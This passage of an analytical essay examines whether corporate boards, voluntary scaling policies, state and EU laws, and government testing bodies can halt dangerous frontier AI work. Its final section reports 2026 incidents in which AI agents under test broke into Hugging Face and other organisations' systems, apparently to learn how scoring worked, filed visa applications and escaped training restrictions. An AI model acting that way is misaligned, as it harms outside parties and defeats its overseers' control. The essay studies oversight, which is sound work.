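The episode is weak evidence of whether a board could stop a dangerous project, because the directors never claimed to be stopping one. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal found in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their powers, and attributed their decision to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about the safety of OpenAI's products. Toner later said, however, that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. Still, dismissing the chief executive was the board's strongest power, and the directors could not keep him out of the job.

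### Could the decision have stood?

The directors could have explained Altman's dismissal better. Sutskever later testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the outside directors, so they had material to show the staff. They could also have waited a few months. Employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. After the sale, employees would have had less money at stake in whether Altman returned. These two small changes might together have kept more people at the company, though many employees supported Altman for reasons other than money.

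Microsoft was a bigger obstacle. It supplied OpenAI's computers, held a licence to much of its technology and could afford to hire everyone who wanted to leave. To win a long standoff, the board would have needed Microsoft to stay neutral, or a contract that stopped it from using the licence to rebuild OpenAI in-house. Microsoft had little reason to accept either, and OpenAI had negotiated the contract when it badly needed the money, so much more of the history would have had to be different.

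With better preparation, the directors might have kept Altman out, but they would probably have been left with a much smaller company. Altman would have continued his work at Microsoft with many of the same researchers and no nonprofit above him. As in Harvey's counterfactual about a President Gore, a different decision might not have changed the result much.

### What the attorneys general asked for

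In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, because both supervise charities. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the group of "serious misconceptions". OpenAI had already said, after pressure from both states, that the nonprofit would stay in control.

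The restructuring went through in October. The commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors have to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The profit cap disappeared. In return for not objecting, the states obtained several conditions, which appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

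- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its information.

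OpenAI's nonprofit has power over the company's board because it holds a special class of shares, Class N, regardless of how much of the company it owns. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* equates control with ownership, and says the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control because it now owns only 26 per cent of the company, slightly less than Microsoft.

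There are better reasons to doubt the arrangement. The nonprofit's board can give up its Class N shares. It must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, which gives the attorney general time to go to court but no automatic veto. The conditions also require only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board, so the others can sit on both the supervising board and the supervised one. And although the safety committee oversees development as well as release, its explicit power to halt covers releases, so it may not extend to internal models like the one largely responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

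A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, but it is hardly reassuring. A future board would also face some of the same pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first.

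The wording of OpenAI's promises has been less stable than its legal structure. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the 2024 version no longer mentioned safety. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, set out five principles without repeating the charter's promise to assist a safer rival. Altman wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may overstate the change, because the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June and the states' conditions refer to it. But California's list of changes that need advance notice includes OpenAI's mission but not its charter.

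### Anthropic's trustees

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, also as a public benefit corporation. They created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to balance investors' influence. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety and national security, and arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) gives the original schedule, under which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually a majority of three.

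The trustees' independence could still be weaker than it looks. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post, argues that stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The Trust has appointed directors, among them Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent. But appointing a director whom investors accept doesn't show that the trustees could appoint one whom investors opposed. OpenAI's directors had clearer powers on paper, but Sam Altman returned as chief executive days after they fired him in 2023.

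### Thresholds and safeguards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, dealt more directly with the decision to stop. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described this as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

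The rules had their first serious test in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest model, Claude Opus 4, would not help novices make such weapons. The company turned on the ASL-3 safeguards, which included classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers) and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without a policy like this one. The policy gave busy people all over the company a reason to prioritize the work, which needed their help.

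On 14 May Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against theft of model weights by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. That reasoning may well be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it.

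### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that separated what it would do alone from what it thought every developer should do. The table summarises Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of rivals | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that small groups will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
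| Help expert teams make weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise governments | The same argument for well-resourced attackers |
| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the model's abilities, its behaviour and how the company monitors it | A strong argument that it will not do so |
| Help compress two years of AI progress into one | Research better security, log all critical development work and test models for hidden problems | A strong argument covering hostile states, insiders (including the chief executive) and the AI itself |

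Anthropic has dropped its general pledge to pause but still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made a good case for its safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. It does not promise to stop in a close race against careless rivals, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

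The new policy added Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. The reports cover public models and the most dangerous internal ones, and must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the danger anyway, its board and the Trust must both approve the report. An outside expert must review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

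### Anthropic's reasons

The policy's stated reason is that if careful developers stopped alone, careless rivals would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic (2026) adds that tests were much less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not say that the risk was low. But it could not show that the risk was high either, even after supporting a long laboratory trial, and newer models were available by the time such studies finished.

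Higher levels would also have been much harder to reach. They implied protecting a model's weights from state-backed hackers, and a report by the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable of them as "currently not possible". Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years, and that he knew of no plausible way to be ready in time without something like a pause, perhaps for years. The old pledge was therefore likely to become a very heavy burden quite soon.

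Karnofsky disagrees with part of the official explanation. He doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. His main objection to the old rules was that they made it tempting for employees to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because concluding that it had might force the company to stop.

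Some news coverage, including Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, linked the change to a dispute with the US defence department. The timing suggests a connection, but Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year.

### The critics

Anthropic's old policy already had an escape clause. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version allowed exceptions only in an "extreme emergency", while the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones was about to pass a threshold. They doubted that the company would ever have paused, but they still criticise it for letting people believe that its pledge to do so was binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

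They also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old pledge, doing so would have publicly embarrassed the company, while a pause would have been a costly and therefore credible warning to governments. If the company instead reports that the risk is unacceptable and justifies a release anyway, the report will not have the same effect. Chris Painter, the director of METR, which evaluates AI models, liked the new reports but worried about "frog-boiling", in which a company talks itself into one small increase in danger after another.

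Williams and Freund nevertheless ended up more positive than they began, because they think an honest policy is better than a promise that nobody expects the company to keep. Their argument is persuasive as a judgement of Anthropic, but it is a discouraging one for voluntary pledges in general. Companies can still pause without a pledge, as both did with some of their work between July and September 2026.

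### Why the limits gave way

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to act but depended on employees and on Microsoft, who could take the company's work elsewhere. Anthropic has not had a similar confrontation. It changed its rules before they could lead to one, and explained the change mostly by pointing to its rivals. Both companies also need investors to keep paying for compute, and investors have less reason to fund a company that may stop development while others continue.

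The earlier detection model assumed that a cheat who is caught loses the prize. A company that openly rewrites its own rule can keep the prize, so it only has to weigh G against the embarrassment. Biologists who broke the NIH rules could lose their grants, and a utility that left INPO could lose its insurance. Anthropic's board, by contrast, can change the scaling policy after consulting the Trust and does not need the Trust's consent. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions by July 2026, five of them from that year. Some revision is sensible when the technology changes so quickly, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision fixes the policy or weakens it.

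### From company policy to law

The strongest defence of these policies is that they gave lawmakers something to copy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. Williams and Freund, like Anthropic, describe the frameworks as a basis for later laws. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, and others might have supplied the idea without Anthropic, since Karnofsky was already developing it with METR in 2023. But legislators could point to companies that were already doing much of what they wanted to require.

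Laws have borrowed from the safety frameworks that AI companies wrote for themselves. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12). New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice, drawn up under Article 56, describes the framework they can use to do this.

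These laws make it harder for a company to ignore its own policy, but they leave it much freedom to decide what to put in the policy. Under SB 53, a developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

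## Government testing bodies and frontier AI laws

Governments began testing frontier AI models in 2023, and several have since passed laws regulating the companies that build them. The testing bodies in Britain and the United States test a model only when its developer agrees. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the European Union (EU) can take a dangerous model off its market. None of these laws lets an official stop a training run. A 2024 California bill came close to allowing this, but the governor vetoed it.

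### Testing by invitation

The British government announced a taskforce on frontier AI in April 2023, gave it £100 million and put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge. That November it hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States and China were among the 28 countries that signed the summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several leading companies also agreed to let governments test their next models before release, but no law required them to.

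The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the same time and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration has renamed the institute twice. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the first new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and called the center "pro-innovation, pro-science". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump wants people to call AI "Super Intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter who said "AI" at a briefing on why all US flights had stopped.

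The US centre tests the models that companies choose to give it. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the centre that month, and OpenAI and Anthropic already had them. The British institute also tests leading models before release. Neither body can block a release, and a company that disliked its results could refuse to hand over its next model.

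The American centre also has little protection from its own government. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman* (2026) reports that the centre's director resigned after three months. In June 2026 a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guarding American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation among the centre's duties, which fits poorly with providing neutral test results that other countries might want to rely on.

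Belfield hoped an international agency would grow out of the network linking these institutes. The network first met in November 2024, with delegates from eight countries and the EU but not China. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) records a joint test of models in several languages and $11 million in pledges for research on deepfakes and fraud. Shared test methods would help a future inspectorate, but the network has no right to inspect anyone.

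### The two budgets

In November 2026, an article in Delo (2026) by the researchers Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin put the US centre's annual budget at $15 million and the British institute's at nearly $90 million. Other sources support both figures. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. IFP, an American think tank, adds another $5 million because the centre is spending a $10 million loan from a government technology fund over two years. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the British institute's annual budget at about £66 million, or $89 million at the exchange rate of October 2026. The British government then promised the institute another £120 million in that month's budget.

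The gap is striking because American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one, by a count Lee and Hedlin cite. Even the British budget is smaller than INPO's was in 2010. IFP estimates that even a minimal version of the US centre would need $26 million. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to make the centre permanent by law, told FedScoop that it probably needs close to $100 million.

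The comparison understates what the American government can do. Experts from other agencies take part in the centre's tests, and since June 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) has had the job of deciding which models have the most dangerous cyber abilities. But those agencies have other work, and the public sees much less of what they find.

### Blocking a model without an AI law

The NSA got that job from an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order states that nothing in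 this scheme authorises a compulsory licence for AI models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department nevertheless used export-control law to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

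The department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed in return to work with the government on standards and releases for future models and to tell it about malicious activity. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved. Sam Altman said he did not object to extensive testing but did not like "the government picking the customers".

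The episode is the best evidence so far that a government can halt a frontier model quickly. It also raises concerns about the fifth task, restraining the overseers, because officials gave few reasons, applied no published test, and acted while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon for labeling it a supply-chain risk. Ghaffary and Eastland note in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that lawyers questioned whether export controls can regulate access to a model at all. A similar order on an unfinished model might disrupt training at a company with many foreign engineers, but no official has tried this.

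Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by law. California's legislature had tried to write such a law two years earlier.

### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill required developers, before training such a model, to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely, which the bill defined to include stopping its training.

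A developer would have been barred from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The same rule would have applied to a company's own use of the model, except for training and reasonable evaluation. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and companies would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

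Wiener softened the bill in August 2024, partly at Anthropic's suggestion. He dropped a planned state agency and let the attorney general seek fines only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still seek an injunction against a company that broke the rules, even if no harm had occurred.

The bill's supporters included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They argued that it mostly required companies to do what they had already promised, and that complying would cost little compared with a $100 million training run. They also said that companies could abandon voluntary promises under pressure. That argument looks stronger now that Anthropic has withdrawn its pledge to pause.

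The bill's opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress from California. OpenAI said the federal government should handle national security risks. Others argued that the law should regulate harmful uses instead of the technology, and that developers would stop publishing open models if they could be held liable for what other people did with them. The bill partly addressed the concern about open models by applying its shutdown requirement only to copies the developer still controlled, but the worry about liability remained.

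Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a risky setting, and said that rules should be based on better evidence about what AI can do. He accepted that the state needed enforceable safety rules, and asked a group of experts to help design them.

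His first reason is hard to take at face value, because the law he signed the next year has the same compute threshold and puts most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His defenders can reply that a threshold matters less when the duties are lighter.

### Three states copy each other

Newsom signed that law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto (California Governor's Office, 2025). It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It also gives whistleblowers legal protection. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it kills or injures someone. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

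New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a rule against deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that removed the rule and brought the law close to California's SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report incidents, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

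Illinois revived another idea from SB 1047, the independent audit. Its SB 315, which Governor J. B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are serious gaps. The public will see a summary. Such an audit can catch a company that violates its framework, but a company with a weak framework could still pass.

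All three laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, which includes nearly every major developer in the world. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed the compute threshold today, but cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The state agencies that receive the reports will need to grow as that number rises.

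### Private verifiers

California took a different approach to auditing in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 creates a legal status for private bodies called independent verification organisations. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with rules on independence and integrity. Supporters hope private verifiers can hire experts and update their tests faster than a state agency could.

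GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for verifiers by January 2028. The agency must first consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An auditor then applies to become a verifier, describing its staff and the tests it plans to use. If the agency approves, AI companies can hire the auditor to assess their models. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending or removing verifiers, for example over a conflict of interest, a misleading report or poor cybersecurity.

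No company has to hire a verifier. The main legal benefit of hiring one is that, if someone sues over harm caused by a model, the court can consider the company's audit to a recognised standard, though this does not settle the case. Two provisions from earlier versions of the bill were dropped. The first would have given companies a defence against some lawsuits if a verifier had certified their models. The second, from a later version, would have created a state commission to write safety standards, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

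Companies may shop for lenient verifiers. The law lets a verifier charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But a verifier that fails a model may still lose the customer. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis with the banks that paid them to rate mortgage securities.

Shopping around could work even if every verifier were honest. Suppose a risky model has a 20 per cent chance of passing with any one verifier, and the verifiers' mistakes are independent. A company that tried five verifiers and publicised only the best result would get a pass about 67 per cent of the time. The law does little to expose this practice. Verifiers must report every year on their methods, funding and governance, but they don't have to tell the state which models they assessed or which ones failed.

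Lee and Hedlin suggest that an industry association or a government agency should choose and pay the auditors. That would remove most of the auditors' incentive to be lenient, although an association run by AI companies would need some independence from them. An easier fix would be to require verifiers to register each assessment before starting it, so that companies could not hide the ones they failed. The problem is milder in Illinois, where audits are compulsory, but it remains because companies hire the auditors.

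### The European Union's powers

The EU AI Act's rules for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents from developers and evaluate models itself, including by asking for access to the source code. If an evaluation raises serious concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce it. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or require the company to withdraw the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

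For a company with sales of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion. If breaking a rule would earn the company €5 billion, then in the earlier payoff model the EU would need about a 77 per cent chance of catching it to deter it. With a single fine of €1 million, roughly the maximum in California, the chance would have to be 99.98 per cent. Losing the European market would add to the penalty, so the real threshold in Europe is probably lower.

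The Commission may also hear about a powerful model during training, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the EU's compute threshold. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and use it only inside its laboratories, or sell it only outside Europe, and the Commission could not order the company to stop.

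### Which tasks the laws perform

The table sets the laws against the five tasks of a control institution.

| Law | See | Decide | Halt | Enforce | Restrain the overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety plans, incident reports, yearly audits | Company decides, but may not release a model with unreasonable risk | Court order sought by the attorney general | Fines linked to training costs | Courts |
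| SB 53 | Published frameworks, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Company decides | No | Fines up to $1 million | Courts |
| RAISE Act | Similar, with reports within 72 hours | Company decides | No | Fines up to $3 million | Courts |
| SB 315 | Similar, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Company decides | No | Fines | Courts, and independence rules for auditors |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary assessments | Company decides | No | Verifiers can lose their status | Conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers |
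| EU AI Act | Documents, evaluations, early notice of large models | Company decides at first, but the Commission can overrule it | Sale in the EU only | Fines up to 3 per cent of turnover | EU courts |

Most of the progress has been on the first task. None of these laws requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. Only SB 1047 offered a way to stop training before anyone was hurt, and the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge first.

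### If Newsom had signed

Reversing the veto easily satisfies the minimal-rewrite rule, since Newsom's signature alone would have made SB 1047 law. It also does fairly well on Levy's test of how close he came to signing. Newsom had signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, and he waited until the day before his deadline to reject this one. But he had already worried publicly about the bill's "chilling effect" on open-source AI, so a signature was plausible but not likely.

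Annual audits would have started in 2026, two years earlier than in Illinois. Companies would also have had to build and maintain a way to shut down a training run, which no current state law requires. The attorney general would have had few staff able to judge whether a company was being careless, because the August amendments had removed the agency meant to supply that expertise. The first injunction might have taken months of argument between expert witnesses.

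The bill might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either. OpenAI's agents carried it out during testing, and the bill's rule on unreasonable risk did not cover reasonable evaluation. A lawyer could have argued that letting agents reach another company's systems was not reasonable, and the state could then have asked a court to stop similar tests. OpenAI would also have needed a written plan for such risks before it trained the model.

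The power to halt might not have lasted either. Hochul removed New York's ban on risky deployments independently of Newsom, which suggests that similar provisions would have met the same resistance in other states. A law as strong as SB 1047 would also have given its opponents a better reason to ask Congress to override it. But repealing a law is harder than stopping a bill, and companies that had already built shutdown systems would have had less to gain from a repeal.

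The veto probably affected what companies disclose only temporarily, because SB 53 and the laws modeled on it restored most of that disclosure within two years. It had a greater effect on the power to halt, because it blocked a weak but real tool that no state has since replaced.

### Who should make the rules

Congress could pre-empt all of these state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The administration has kept trying to block state laws, and Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. It also reports that members of both parties published draft legislation in June 2026 that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

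Companies reasonably object to following 50 sets of rules, but this objection applies less to the three frontier laws than to other AI legislation because the three are so similar. For the same reason, Illinois barred its own cities from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants Congress to build on the three state laws and then override them. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes annual audits, a permanent federal testing centre and compulsory testing of the most capable models before release. It also proposes that certified assessors report regularly on models used inside companies and on how far AI is speeding up AI research. The government would then learn about work that release tests miss. The centre could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it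 missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

There is a case for separating testing from permission, because companies have less reason to lobby a tester with no veto and may show it more. But someone else then needs the power to block a release, and OpenAI's plan gives that power only to the developer. The deadline rule is also risky while the centre has $15 million a year, because an overworked tester would often miss deadlines, most likely on the newest and least familiar models.

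Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law currently requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 sets no reporting deadlines. A federal statute that added compulsory testing to the state rules would therefore be an improvement, even without a veto. If the Congress that takes office in January 2027 overrode the state laws without replacing them, the government would lose most of its current legal rights to know what American companies are building.

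## The 2026 AI agent incidents and what they produced

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had also strayed outside their tests. The incidents caused no known injuries, but they alarmed people in a position to act, so they are a good test of whether a warning shot creates institutions. Within three months, companies had paused some of their most advanced work, six of them had signed a safety accord with President Trump, and the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. But by the start of December, nobody in the federal government had gained any new legal power over a frontier AI company.

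### The incidents and the pauses

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked.

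On 30 July Anthropic said its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests going back to April, and in September it reported a fourth case. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website between May and August, and that the public learned of this only in October.

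The companies reacted first. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) it was using to prepare its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside cyber tests and stopped its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after classifying it as the first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety policy. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

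On 20 September another OpenAI agent broke its restrictions during training. The company then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

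These pauses were the quickest response to the incidents and the only one that stopped any work. They are also evidence that companies can sometimes pause despite competition. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both in trouble at about the same time, so each probably lost less ground by stopping than it would have in an ordinary month. Each also decided for itself when to start again, and no outsider had the authority to check that the work had stopped.

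### Letters and pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, another of the year's appeals, was not binding either.

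Embedded evaluators might get the access to internal models that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack lacked. Their value depends on who picks them, what they are allowed to publish and whether a company can remove them. Amodei's other two steps are harder, because an agreement between rivals to slow down could break antitrust law and global cooperation requires willing governments.

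### The White House accord

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies developing frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
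- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The two-page accord also says companies should ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. That clause is good evidence that the incidents influenced the text. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

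Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. The closest thing it has to an enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The FTC might treat a broken public promise as deception, but the accord has not been tested this way. A moral commitment can also depend on who made it, and Jensen Huang, who signed for Nvidia, resigned as its chief executive in November.

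The accord calls for the industry to police itself, but it doesn't include shared inspections and grades like INPO's. Each company runs its own controls, and none of the four layers lets a company learn how badly another is doing.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It first met on 15 October and, according to a White House summary, will last 120 days, which takes it into February 2027. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees, which cover reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and responsibility. A separate working group, led by Clayton and the national cyber director, oversees how companies carry out the accord.

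The committee on reporting is the most relevant to the incidents. Its job includes developing ways for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the force's charter also raises the question of whether the law should require such warnings. Clayton said the public wants to know that "the government is the cop on the beat". So far the force can only recommend rules.

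Two of the agencies represented on it or working with it, the FTC and the Justice Department, do have legal powers. They can demand documents and go to court, but only under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Clayton said one or the other would deal with wrongdoing, and an FTC official had already confirmed to Reuters in September an industry-wide investigation of AI companies.

### The channel with China

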